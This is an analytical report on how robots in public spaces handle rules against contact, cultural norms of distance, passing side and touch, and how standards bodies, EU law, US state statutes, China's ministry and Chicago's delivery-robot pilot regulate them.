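The ASIMOV-2.0 scores don't reflect cases on which people disagree, because the researchers removed them. Five people answered the questions about each written scenario, and scenarios with low consensus were dropped. Images were kept only if at least 80% of raters agreed that a forbidden object was present. This filtering is sensible for producing a reliable answer key, but people often disagree about social norms on a pavement. A model could get a perfect score and still be unable to judge well whether a robot may brush past someone in a queue.

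### Newer models and outside tests

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models in which one model plans a task and delegates the movements to another. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark that tests the planning model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planning model has to refuse tasks that violate operating limits, trigger protective stops when people are too close or hardware fails, avoid assigning the movement model tasks it can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

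The second of these abilities is directly relevant to a ban on contact. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby" and resumes work only once the area is clear. This is the developer's account of its own product. A needless stop usually wastes time, while a mistaken restart can injure someone, so a careful designer might let the model trigger a stop but require the distance sensors to confirm that the area is clear before the robot moves again.

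*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, makes the broader objection that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because testing a model doesn't certify the complete robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own scheme to fill those gaps, but the objection holds without it, since a robot with worn brakes may stop too late even if its model always triggers the stop in time.

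Outside Google, *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused in half of them or fewer. Four instructions are far too few to rank the models, but refusing in most trials is a low standard for an order that any person would recognise as violent.

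Little of this work concerns public spaces. ASIMOV-2.0's limits are mainly about lifting, gripping and handling objects. The Gemini Robotics 2 demonstrations include a humanoid putting a watering can on a shelf, a robot tying knots and the four-legged robot Spot fetching popcorn. The injury reports cover a wider range of accidents, but Jindal and colleagues note that over half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home. The test of stopping near people is the most relevant to a station or pavement, but a worker walking up to a humanoid in a workshop is a much simpler case than a constant crowd.

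### Judgements that arrive too late

A robot has to recognise a danger early enough to prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment in a video at which a humanoid could have done so. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds. The models could also see in the video how the accident happened, whereas a robot has to decide before it happens.

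Newer models are faster, but their timing is still imprecise. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds when Gemini Robotics ER 2 is used to find key moments in videos of tasks, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Earlier results came from different videos, so this doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

Developers can use a smaller model that runs on the robot, but the smaller models in ASIMOV-2.0 generally judged risks less accurately. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. A small model made up part of the difference when it reasoned for longer before answering, but this used up some of the time saved. A constitution therefore suits decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as whether to accept an instruction or enter a playground.

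### Whether a written rule applied by a learned model is fixed

People can read a constitution, argue about it and delete a line, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. It makes little difference that a model drafted the text, provided that people approve the final version and the robot can't amend it afterwards. If automatic amendment continues while the robot is in service, the text becomes a learned norm written in English. The amended constitution is nearly 34,000 characters long, or about twelve typed pages, so an inspector could easily miss a harmful exception.

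The larger problem is that the model can change while the text stays the same. After a manufacturer installs a new version, "unless the touch cannot hurt them" may permit contact that it forbade the day before, and an inspector comparing the two constitutions will find no difference. Freezing the model as well would make its behaviour more stable, but nobody could say what the rule forbids without testing it on one scene after another. Even with fixed wording, a rule applied by a learned model isn't a fixed prohibition like a speed limit in the safety filter.

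A model that disagrees with people in more than a tenth of test cases is clearly less reliable than engineers require safety functions to be. Jindal and colleagues name IEC 61508, a standard that grades how reliable such functions must be. For a function in constant use, the lowest grade allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

Some systems keep the rules in ordinary language but use conventional software for the final check. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several. Safety Chip checks each proposed action against rules about the order of events, blocks violations and has the model propose another action. RoboGuard checks whole plans against rules suited to the context, and CORE identifies safe regions in the camera image and filters the robot's commands accordingly. With a rule such as "do not enter the platform until the train has stopped", the software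 can check the order of events exactly. It still needs a camera or a timetable signal to detect whether the train has stopped, and if a model translated the rule into formal terms, someone should check the translation.

For a contact ban, the safest arrangement is to use the constitution only to forbid actions. The model that reads it can block an action that the safety filter would allow, such as a slow approach to a frightened child, but it cannot permit one that the filter blocks. If the model wrongly permits something, the fixed limits still apply. Wrongful refusals are still a problem and can be dangerous in a moving crowd, so the robot needs a safe way to refuse.

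Google DeepMind also uses several layers of safety measures. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety at the top and separate systems below it that avoid collisions. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Extra layers help only if they fail in different situations. If the model and the collision-avoidance systems rely on the same camera, both will miss anyone it can't see.

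## Norms that differ between cultures and places

A robot told to "pass people politely" has to move differently in Bonn than in Singapore, because pedestrians in the two cities tend to pass each other on opposite sides. How a robot should adapt to a new place depends on what differs there.

Some norms differ only in degree. Almost everyone wants strangers to keep some distance, but the preferred distance varies, and a robot that gets it slightly wrong makes people uncomfortable. Other norms are choices between equally good conventions, such as passing on the left or the right. It matters only that everyone makes the same choice, and a robot that passes on the wrong side gets in people's way. People may also disagree about whether an act is acceptable at all, such as a robot touching a stranger's arm. A robot that wrongly assumes touch is acceptable does something to people that they consider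 off limits.

### How close is too close

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski et al., 2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants imagined being one of two figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. Preferred distances differed significantly between countries. For every 10 °C higher the average temperature, people let strangers come about 8 cm closer but kept those they were close to about 13 cm further away.

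Differences within a country can be larger than this. According to *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, the 614 Croatians surveyed kept strangers 109 cm away on average, with a standard deviation of 29 cm. If their answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds chose a distance between 80 and 138 cm. A robot that kept the average distance would be too close for half of them, and it would have to stay 156 cm away to satisfy 95%. The share of people a designer wants to satisfy can therefore affect the robot's distance more than climate does.

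The survey is weak evidence for how much clearance a robot should leave, because respondents were asked about talking to a person, not about a machine passing them. It also measured stated preferences, which may differ from behavior. Some national samples were small. Lifehacker lists Romania among the countries that greatly value personal space, but only 56 Romanians took part, 8 of them men. The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* calls Argentinians "the most touchy-feely nation", although the survey didn't cover touch. A developer who relaxed the contact ban in Argentina because of that description would be treating a preference about distance as permission to touch.

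Even the ranking of countries by preferred distance can change with the method. An influential theory from 1966 classed southern Europeans as a "contact culture" and Asians as a "noncontact" one. In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* (2026), Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues had 305 students in Spain, Italy and Japan watch six figures, one of them a robot, approach on a screen and stop each one when it came too close. The Japanese students let the figures come closest, and the Spanish students stopped them earliest. Iandolo and colleagues caution that people may behave differently face to face. Their score also averages responses to the robot and five human figures, so it doesn't show how close the students would let a robot come.

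### How people pass each other

ACME, the dataset from Marpally and colleagues, records what pedestrians do. Eight teams in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany collected 29 hours of recordings from seven types of robot, all steered by people. Seven of the teams also filmed a total of 43.5 hours of pedestrians from above. The Spanish team did not, so the findings about pedestrians cover the other four countries.

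To find the preferred passing side, the researchers recorded the positions of pairs of moving pedestrians at their closest point, counting only pairs who came within 4 m of each other. People in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but less clearly in narrow corridors. In dense crowds, people often followed one another in lanes, so in many pairs one person was in front of the other at the closest point.

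Distances depended more visibly on layout. People accepted less space at their sides in corridors than in open areas. In open areas, the space they kept in front was similar across sites. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing the differences in side clearance to culture, because corridors with the same label can have different widths.

Seven of the eight sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum in Japan, so the data include few of the people a robot would meet outside a primary school or a care home. Only one of the campuses is in Germany. The teams also used different robots. The Singapore operators had a 40 cm tall robot dog announce itself in more kinds of situations than the Spanish team did with a 1.33 m tall robot. Marpally and colleagues attribute this to the robots' visibility, but a reader who saw only the country labels might mistake it for a cultural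 difference. The researchers plan to run several robots at the same site.

Marpally and colleagues compared paths planned by two navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, with those of human drivers. Both models were trained partly on SCAND, and both did worse on ACME. ViNT's end point was off by an average of 0.46 m on SCAND and 0.85 m on ACME, and NoMaD's by 0.79 m and 1.44 m. However, their errors on another dataset, MuSoHu, were similar to those on ACME (0.83 m for ViNT and 1.53 m for NoMaD), so the larger errors may come from unfamiliar data in general rather than from unfamiliar cultures.

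Models that predict pedestrians' movements had the same difficulty. The most recent of the five, MoFlow, learned from two small, mostly outdoor datasets. On those datasets, it mispredicted where someone would be 4.8 seconds later by 0.41 m. For moving pedestrians in ACME, it was off by 1.06 m, even though the test counted only the best of 20 guesses. A planner that relied on such predictions could easily misjudge a clearance of 0.5 m. Neither test separates errors by country. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to train a model in one country and test it in another, in similar corridors with similar crowds.

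### Accepting a robot and accepting its touch

Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about 1 m tall and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The average answer was 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each country. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen respondent in Germany would be more accepting than one in Japan 56% of the time.

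The reasons for accepting the robot seemed to differ more. In Germany, acceptance was directly linked to finding the robot useful and interesting and not feeling angry about it, while in Japan it was directly linked to trust, surprise and a lack of fear. These links are better read as associations because everyone answered all the questions in a single survey, though the paper treats them as causal. The Japanese participants also expected more physical threat from the robot, which would suggest a larger clearance in Japan, whereas the screen experiment by Iandolo and colleagues would suggest a smaller one.

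People who accept a robot in their city may still not want it to touch their arm. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) had three GPT models describe touches to the bare forearm that would express emotions such as anger, love or gratitude. The prompts specified Chinese culture, Belgian culture or no culture. Ninety people judged whether the touches were appropriate. The table shows how often Chinese and Belgian participants called them inappropriate.

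| Participants | Touches written for | Robot touches person | Person touches robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | China | 29% | 12% |
| Belgian | China | 40% | 19% |
| Belgian | Belgium | 29% | 12% |
| Chinese | Belgium | 35% | 30% |

Participants objected less often to touches written for their own culture. But they still rejected 29% of the robot's touches in that case, even though they could call a touch appropriate if it suited any scenario. Whether the robot or the person did the touching mattered more when the culture matched. A developer therefore can't make robot touch acceptable just by telling a language model which country the robot is in.

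The percentages are uncertain because each comes from only nine people, who judged 36 touches each. They read descriptions of the touches in English and were not touched themselves. The touches were also unusual. One suggestion for expressing anger in Belgium was a swift slap to the back of the hand, which a delivery robot would not need to do.

### What happens when developers pool the data

Suppose a robot learns from recordings how far to move sideways when it meets someone head-on. Drivers in half of the recordings moved 0.6 m to the right, and those in the other half moved 0.6 m to the left. A model trained to minimise its average squared error learns the mean of the two:

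0.5 × 0.6 m − 0.5 × 0.6 m = 0

The robot heads straight for the oncoming person, which none of the drivers did. If 70% of the recordings came from places where people pass on the right, the robot would move 0.24 m to the right. That is too little in those places and the wrong direction where people pass on the left.

Learning from raters' comparisons leads to a similar problem. If half of the raters prefer the right side and half the left, the reward model scores both sides equally, and the robot takes whichever is slightly faster. A diffusion planner can represent both options without averaging them, but if it picks each side half the time, it will be on the wrong side in half of its encounters wherever it operates.

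ACME comes close to this even split. About 13.9 hours of its robot recordings come from the United States, Germany and Spain, where people walk on the right, and 15.4 hours from Singapore and Japan, where they walk on the left. Its pedestrian tracks are less balanced, with 81% from Singapore and Japan. A model trained on all the tracks without location information could therefore predict that people in Michigan will pass on the left.

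A model that receives camera images might infer the country from the surroundings, but its choice of side would then depend on clues such as the style of the signs, which could be misleading in an international airport. Giving the model the location explicitly is safer, and Marpally and colleagues make this possible by sorting the recordings by site.

Averaging does less harm when the norm is a distance. If people in one city want 0.5 m and people in another want 0.9 m, a robot that keeps 0.7 m is slightly too far away in the first city and slightly too close in the second.

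Pooling ratings of touch from different places can make a robot follow one place's norm in another. Suppose 80% of people in one city accept a tap on the arm from a robot that needs to get past, but only 10% in a second city do. If each city supplies half of the ratings, 45% of the raters accept the tap, and a robot that follows the majority won't tap anyone. If the first city supplies two thirds of the ratings, acceptance rises to 57%, and the robot will tap people in both cities, although 90% of people in the second city object.

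### Four remedies

Designers can apply one strict rule everywhere, combine a fixed rule with a local setting, train a separate model for each region, or let the robot learn on site.

| Remedy | Contact ban | Passing side |
|---|---|---|
| One strict rule everywhere | Works in every country, but the robot refuses welcome handshakes | "Keep right" is wrong in Japan; "stop and let people pass" blocks crowds |
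| Fixed rule with a local setting | The same ban, with more clearance where people want it | A switch between left and right |
| Separate models by region | Must stay outside the models to remain fixed | Can capture local exceptions if there are enough data |
| Learning on site | The robot would have to touch people to learn from their reactions | The robot can watch how pedestrians pass one another |

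The contact ban works well as a strict rule because it doesn't depend on a correct description of the local culture. A strict rule also reduces testing, since the same limit applies wherever the manufacturer sells the robot. But people may reject a robot that ignores their customs. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people accepted robots more when the robots' behaviour matched their cultural norms. A robot that only needs to get past people can probably get most of this benefit by adapting its speed and distance, while still being banned from touching anyone.

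A local setting suits passing side because an inspector can check it in a minute. SoGuDiff has such a setting, on a scale between the two sides. A country-wide setting can be wrong for a particular place, such as a station whose signs tell people to keep to the other side, so the operator needs to set it for each site. Clearance can also be set locally, but only above a fixed minimum. Robots need the same distance to brake in every country, so an operator shouldn't be able to reduce the clearance below that distance, even where people stand close together.

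Regional models could learn customs that nobody has written down, such as how much less strictly people follow a convention in a narrow corridor. However, dividing the data leaves little for each region. ACME's robot recordings, for example, include only 2.4 hours from Germany. Each model also needs its own safety evidence. If each must show a contact rate below one in a million, which takes 3 million encounters without contact, five regional models would need 15 million. A shared safety filter reduces the testing needed, but each model can still lead the robot into situations where the filter has to intervene.

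A robot can usually learn a strong convention well on site. If 80% of pedestrians in a place pass on the left and the robot follows the majority of 21 independent encounters, it will choose the wrong side about 0.1% of the time. If only 60% pass on the left, it will choose the wrong side about 17% of the time, so it needs to watch for longer. But a convention that weak may not be worth following, and the robot could take the side with more room instead.

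Norms about touch are much harder for a robot to learn by watching people. A pat on the back between friends doesn't show that a robot may do the same to a stranger, and people who greet each other with hugs have not consented to hugs from a robot.

These remedies can be combined. The robot could keep the contact ban and minimum clearance everywhere, use a local setting for which side to pass on, and check that setting by counting which side pedestrians use. If the two don't match, the robot could alert the operator instead of changing sides by itself. This prevents a school group walking on the wrong side from reversing the robot's behaviour for the rest of the day.

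### Whose culture the setting describes

Most of these studies group people by country, although Iandolo and colleagues call country only a "pragmatic proxy" for cultural norms. A national average describes migrants, tourists and members of minorities poorly, and it can also hide differences within the majority. Sorokowska and colleagues found that women generally wanted more distance from strangers than men did, especially in Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and several other countries. In those countries, a robot that keeps the average distance may come too close to many women while leaving men more room than they want.

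People of different nationalities also share the same pavements. Chen, Lee and Rahman (2023), in *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, studied 100 young Taiwanese and 100 young Southeast Asians living in the same place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The distance they preferred depended significantly on whether the other person was a man or a woman and whether people wore masks, and a robot can't get either piece of information from a country setting.

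A robot that adjusts its behaviour to each stranger usually has only their appearance to go by. In *What's appropriate?!*, the philosopher Lena Fiedler imagines a robot in Berlin that addresses elderly women in German but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. She argues that such behaviour could be racist even if the designers meant well. She also objects to a single set of manners for everyone, because it reflects the norms of one group and excludes others.

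A robot can avoid much of this dilemma over distance by responding to what people do. If someone slows down or steps aside early, it can give them more room without guessing their nationality, religion or gender. Similarly, a guide robot can let people choose a language. Neither method is perfect. A person may hide their discomfort or have no room to step aside, so the robot still needs a reasonable default.

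### Norms that treat some people worse

A robot that learns from pedestrians may also learn who usually gives way to whom. Suppose women in some city step aside for oncoming walkers in 90% of encounters and men in 60%. A planner designed to save time might hold its course whenever it estimates at least a 75% chance that the other person will step aside. It would then never give way to women and always give way to men, turning a difference of 30 percentage points in people's behaviour into an absolute one in the robot's. Removing gender from the data might not prevent this, because the model could learn the same pattern from height or gait.

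Fiedler argues that robots shouldn't copy oppressive norms merely because most people follow them. Another reason to treat robots more strictly than pedestrians is that a manufacturer can install the same rude habit in thousands of robots, while a rude pedestrian affects only the people on one pavement. A woman who has to step aside for a robot also can't shame it into changing.

The strongest objection is that somebody has to decide which norms are unjust. A foreign manufacturer that overrides local customs may be imposing its own, and people can find a robot harder to predict if it doesn't behave as they expect. Fiedler acknowledges that her original argument left open what makes a norm just, and says the question has no final answer. She suggests starting with designing for values such as fairness, privacy and respect for human agency, and with asking whether a robot improves what people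 are able to do and be. She describes both approaches as largely conceptual.

Treating everyone identically is not a solution either, because some people need different treatment. A robot should give more room to someone with a white cane, so it has to notice the cane. Fiedler wants robots to treat everyone equally, help with individual needs and avoid collecting personal data to modify their behaviour towards individuals. These aims can conflict when a robot can detect a need only from a camera image. One possible compromise is to let the robot react to the cane immediately but store nothing about the person.

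The objection about imposing foreign values is weak when applied to which side a robot passes on, since nobody is worse off because people in a city walk on the left, and a robot that ignored the convention would only get in the way. The objection is also weaker than it seems when applied to touch. In some communities, people object to touch between unrelated men and women. A robot that tried to follow this norm would have to classify everyone it met by gender and might offend people it misclassified. A robot with a flat ban on contact respects the norm without classifying anyone.

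Before releasing a robot, designers can test whether it gives way equally to different groups of people. Volunteers of different genders, ages and skin colours could walk towards it at the same speed in the same corridor while researchers record how much space it leaves and how often it yields. If it regularly gives way to men but not to women, the designers could require it to decide when to yield from position and speed alone. Staged tests also avoid the need to label passers-by, but they will miss any group the researchers didn't think to invite.

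## Who decides which rules are fixed

Designers who test whether a robot gives way equally to men and women have already decided that it should. Pedestrians had no part in that decision, or in most of the other rules a public robot follows. Standards committees, legislatures and city councils can require a robot to brake or to carry an identification plate, but they mostly let the manufacturer choose how closely it passes people, how long it may block their way, and which of these behaviours its software may learn.

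| Who decides | What they can fix | Procedure | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standards committees | Safety functions such as braking, and how reliable these must be | Experts write a draft and national standards bodies vote on it | Manners that cause no recognised hazard |
| EU legislators | Safety duties for machinery, and which products need outside assessment | Regulation | The technical solution, often with a standard as a guide |
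| US states | Whether robots may use pavements, and who has right of way | Statute | The meaning of terms such as "unreasonably" |
| China's industry ministry | Mandatory national standards | Public comments, then drafting with companies and universities | Whatever the final wording leaves undefined |
| Cities | Where robots may drive, how many, and until when | Permits and pilots | Most of what happens when a robot meets a pedestrian |

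### The service-robot standard

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work outside factories and hospitals. The current edition, ISO (2014), covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people, all of which serve "intended users". It also covers pets and property where appropriate. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the standard doesn't make robots safe enough for public spaces because it has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They think it implicitly assumes that a street has the same hazards as a home or an office.

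They name three things that make public spaces different: crowds, social norms (including the distances people keep from one another) and misbehaviour. Misbehaviour matters because a robot tipped onto its side can't brake, steer or get out of anyone's way. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* cites city records showing that three delivery robots were "flipped" in Chicago in a single month, and that a company had to recover another from a canal.

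A revision of the standard is close to completion. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and in June 2026 ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the final draft as registered for formal approval. The new edition will cover professional and commercial robots as well as personal ones. The 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), excludes cleaning robots, robots that exercise public authority and self-driving cargo transporters, all of which have or may get rules of their own. The standard would therefore cover a guide robot in a station but not a robot scrubbing the floor beside it. Whether it covered a delivery robot would depend on whether the robot counts as a cargo transporter. The draft also contains no requirements for taking part in road traffic.

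The draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact, autonomous decisions and whether people notice the robot. For most hazards it lists the same three kinds of measure: a safe design, protective functions such as an automatic stop, and information for users. Information for users does little for bystanders, who never see the manual. To determine how reliable a safety function must be, the manufacturer estimates how severe an injury could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. A wheelchair user between a wall and a kerb has less chance of avoiding a robot than someone who can step aside, so the estimate for a pavement robot should be based on the wheelchair user.

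None of the draft's clause headings concerns queues, passing sides or blocking the way. Requirements under other headings may touch on these, but the standard mostly covers injuries and leaves manners to the manufacturer. ISO is also working on a document on requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, whereas service robots may be used with people of any age or ability. This difference explains why force limits set for factory workers are poorly suited to robots on pavements.

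Bystanders have no vote in this process. They can comment through their national standards body if they know a draft exists and can work through its 132 pages. The process is also slow. The final draft came twelve years after the 2014 edition, and in that time a manufacturer may have updated its robots' software hundreds of times.

A standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. In the EU, once the Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In China, companies may choose whether to adopt a recommended national standard, but it becomes binding in practice once an administrative rule cites it, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026).

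### Learned safety functions in EU law

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the EU's Machinery Directive, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Under it, most manufacturers may assess their own machinery and declare that it complies. But if a safety function relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent organisation, called a notified body, must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

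The Regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making the machine act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The recorded data must remain available for a year.

These rules give manufacturers a reason to separate learned social norms from fixed limits. If a hand-written filter alone keeps the robot from driving into people, the learned planner arguably performs no safety function, and the manufacturer can let it learn when to yield without involving a notified body. It would be much harder to keep a system like the one in *Turning Safety into Competence* out of the stricter category, because there a learned model certifies actions as safe and a learned policy takes over in an emergency.

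A learned detector that locates people for the filter is a difficult case. It is separate from the filter, but the filter won't protect anyone the detector misses, so it is hard to see how the detector could fall outside the safety function. The meaning of "self-evolving" is also open to argument. The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning on the street. A manufacturer that freezes its model before sale could claim that it no longer evolves, although a frozen model's behavior in an unfamiliar scene is just as hard to predict.

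The Regulation doesn't specify a robot's clearance in metres. Standards supply much of that detail, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that relates its clauses to the Regulation's requirements.

### What "unreasonably interfere" means to a robot

Several American states have passed laws on delivery robots, which the statutes call personal delivery devices. The Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives a robot on a pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but requires it to yield to pedestrians and not "unreasonably interfere" with them. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation requirements* uses the same phrase. The Georgia Code's *Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach* (2022) adds a sound signal at a fixed distance. The D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* sets a fixed rule for lost connections.

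| Place | Open terms | Rules that an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Yield to pedestrians; do not unreasonably interfere with them | Brakes that allow a controlled stop, a plate with a number and contact details, an operator who controls or monitors the robot, $100,000 of liability insurance |
| Arizona | Yield to other traffic, including pedestrians; do not unreasonably interfere with it | Lights at night, and someone who monitors or controls the robot |
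| Georgia | Take due care to avoid collisions; yield to people on foot | A sound when approaching and within six feet of a person or vehicle |
| Washington, D.C. | Operate safely; do not unreasonably interfere with traffic | After losing its connection, alert the operator and, if nobody can take over, stop off the roadway |

A planner can't apply the statute's word "unreasonably" until somebody turns it into a number or trains a model to recognise it. Suppose one company programs its robots to delay nobody for more than 3 seconds, while another trains a model on customers' ratings and its robots end up delaying people for as long as 10 seconds. Both companies can claim to obey the statute. But if the second company has 100 robots that each pass 500 people a day, and 2% of those people wait between 3 and 10 seconds, its robots delay 1,000 people a day for longer than the first company allows.

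A court could decide which of them is right, but few people will sue over eight seconds of interference, so the company's definition stands until someone is hurt or a city intervenes. Florida's section doesn't require the company to publish its threshold or have it approved. Arizona comes a little closer to oversight because it requires someone to monitor or control the robot specifically to prevent unreasonable interference. But that person normally works for the operator and may apply the operator's own definition of unreasonable.

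There is still a good case for open terms, because legislators don't have to foresee every way a robot can be a nuisance and courts can adapt the terms as robots change. For example, a robot parked across a dropped kerb probably interferes unreasonably with wheelchair users, even though Florida's section doesn't mention dropped kerbs. The drawback is that somebody other than the legislature chooses the number, usually without telling anyone.

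Georgia's sound signal shows that a rule can be easy to check and still achieve little. If a robot travels at 1.5 m/s towards someone walking towards it at 1.3 m/s, the signal begins at six feet (1.83 m), 0.65 seconds before they would meet. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the same robot had to begin reacting at 2.1 m to stop in time. The signal gives a blind pedestrian a little warning and a deaf pedestrian none.

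On a busy pavement, the signal could also become constant noise. A six-foot radius covers 10.5 m², so if people were spread at random with an average of one per 10 m², the robot would have someone in range about 65% of the time. A longer range would give more warning but produce even more noise, so the legislature had to accept either less warning or more noise.

Another weakness in Georgia's wording is that the sound rule mentions people in wheelchairs, but the duty to yield in the same section mentions only "persons traveling on foot". Other parts of Georgia's traffic law may protect wheelchair users, and any sensible manufacturer would make its robots yield to them anyway. But if an engineer copied the section word for word into a list of fixed rules, the robot would have to alert wheelchair users with a sound but would not have to yield to them.

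### China's plan for an ethics standard

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the ministry took comments from 3 to 9 December on this and eight other planned standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) stresses that the ministry was consulting on a plan to write the standard, and that nothing was final or in force.

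The proposal would require robots to keep identifying themselves as robots, limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and let users switch off the emotional mode with one touch. According to the Xinhua report by 周 and 张, it would also require users to actively confirm intimate physical interaction. Global Times (2026) adds that users must do so in advance, while Eastern Eye (2026) describes a ban on robots initiating intimate contact without clear consent.

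The differences between these versions would matter to an engineer. If the rule covers all intimate interaction, a robot would need confirmation even when a user hugs it first. If it covers only contact that the robot initiates, the robot could stand still and accept the hug, but someone would have to define "initiates", and initiation is hard to compute. None of the three accounts defines "intimate", and a hand on the shoulder might be intimate in one setting and ordinary in another.

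The word "user" causes a larger problem in public. The student a humanoid hugged in Xi'an was watching a show, and the girl in Cologne was in the street. Neither was using a robot in any ordinary sense. If users must confirm contact, bystanders might have no one to confirm for them, or the robot's owner might confirm as its user. The standard could avoid this by requiring confirmation from the person the robot is about to touch. It would also need a separate rule for children, whose agreement doesn't count as consent in law. Kicks and blows belong with the planned standard on mechanical safety.

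The ministry allows 18 months for drafting, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The participants include public bodies, universities and the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot. Companies already have a large role in China's humanoid standards. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee* (2025) describes a proposed committee of 65 members, with the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of Zhiyuan (AgiBot) as deputy chairs. In its plan for that committee, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, MIIT proposed to draw members from companies, research institutes and universities. It mentioned no seats for consumers, disabled people or parents.

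Manufacturers know which limits their robots can meet, and a standard written without them might require sensors that don't exist. But manufacturers also benefit from terms that their current products already satisfy. People who have been touched by robots against their will could tell the drafters which contact feels intimate, which engineers can't work out from a force reading.

Eighteen months is a short time to draft a standard, but it is long enough for the industry to build many more robots. Global Times cites a ministry official who expected China to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Even if production stays at that level, factories will make about 150,000 more before the drafting period ends in mid-2028.

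### Chicago's pilot, from permit to protest

Cities can act faster than standards committees because they control who may use the pavement. In 2022, Chicago's council approved a pilot for delivery robots (City of Chicago, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*). Companies need a two-year permit and may operate only in certain zones. The city's business and transport departments set the detailed terms without a further council vote. The transport commissioner promised to assess whether the robots could work safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Read literally, this standard is stricter than Florida's ban on unreasonable interference, and no robot or pedestrian could meet it on a busy street. The announcement gave no figure for acceptable inconvenience.

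Chicago licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve Robotics launched its service there in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. That autumn, more than 800 residents signed a petition to pause the pilot over safety and accessibility concerns. Its organiser, Josh Robertson, said he and others had "instinctively" got out of a robot's way as its headlights came towards them. That encounter would probably look like a success in the robot's records, because nobody came too close and nobody waited. A planner trained on such recordings could learn that people make room for robots.

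The companies then asked to cover all of the 1st Ward, one of Chicago's city council districts. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held a virtual meeting on 2 February 2026, and his office circulated an online survey. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reported an early count of about 500 responses, with nearly 83% strongly against expansion. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East* later reported more than 750 responses, with nearly 84% strongly opposed. The petition had grown to about 3,500 signatures. La Spata refused to approve any expansion in the ward, and Coco kept its existing service area there.

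People chose whether to respond to the survey, so it doesn't establish that 84% of the ward's residents felt this way. If strong opponents were ten times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about 34% of residents. A random sample of 400 people would give a far better estimate, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Still, more than 600 people objected strongly enough to say so. Their objections are relevant to deciding whether robots impose on people who never agreed to them, even if most of their neighbours don't mind.

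The survey also covered only expansion. Residents could use it to help keep robots out of a street, but not to request that a robot leave more room or wait at a narrow spot. La Spata made a yes-or-no decision, and the companies kept control of the planner's settings.

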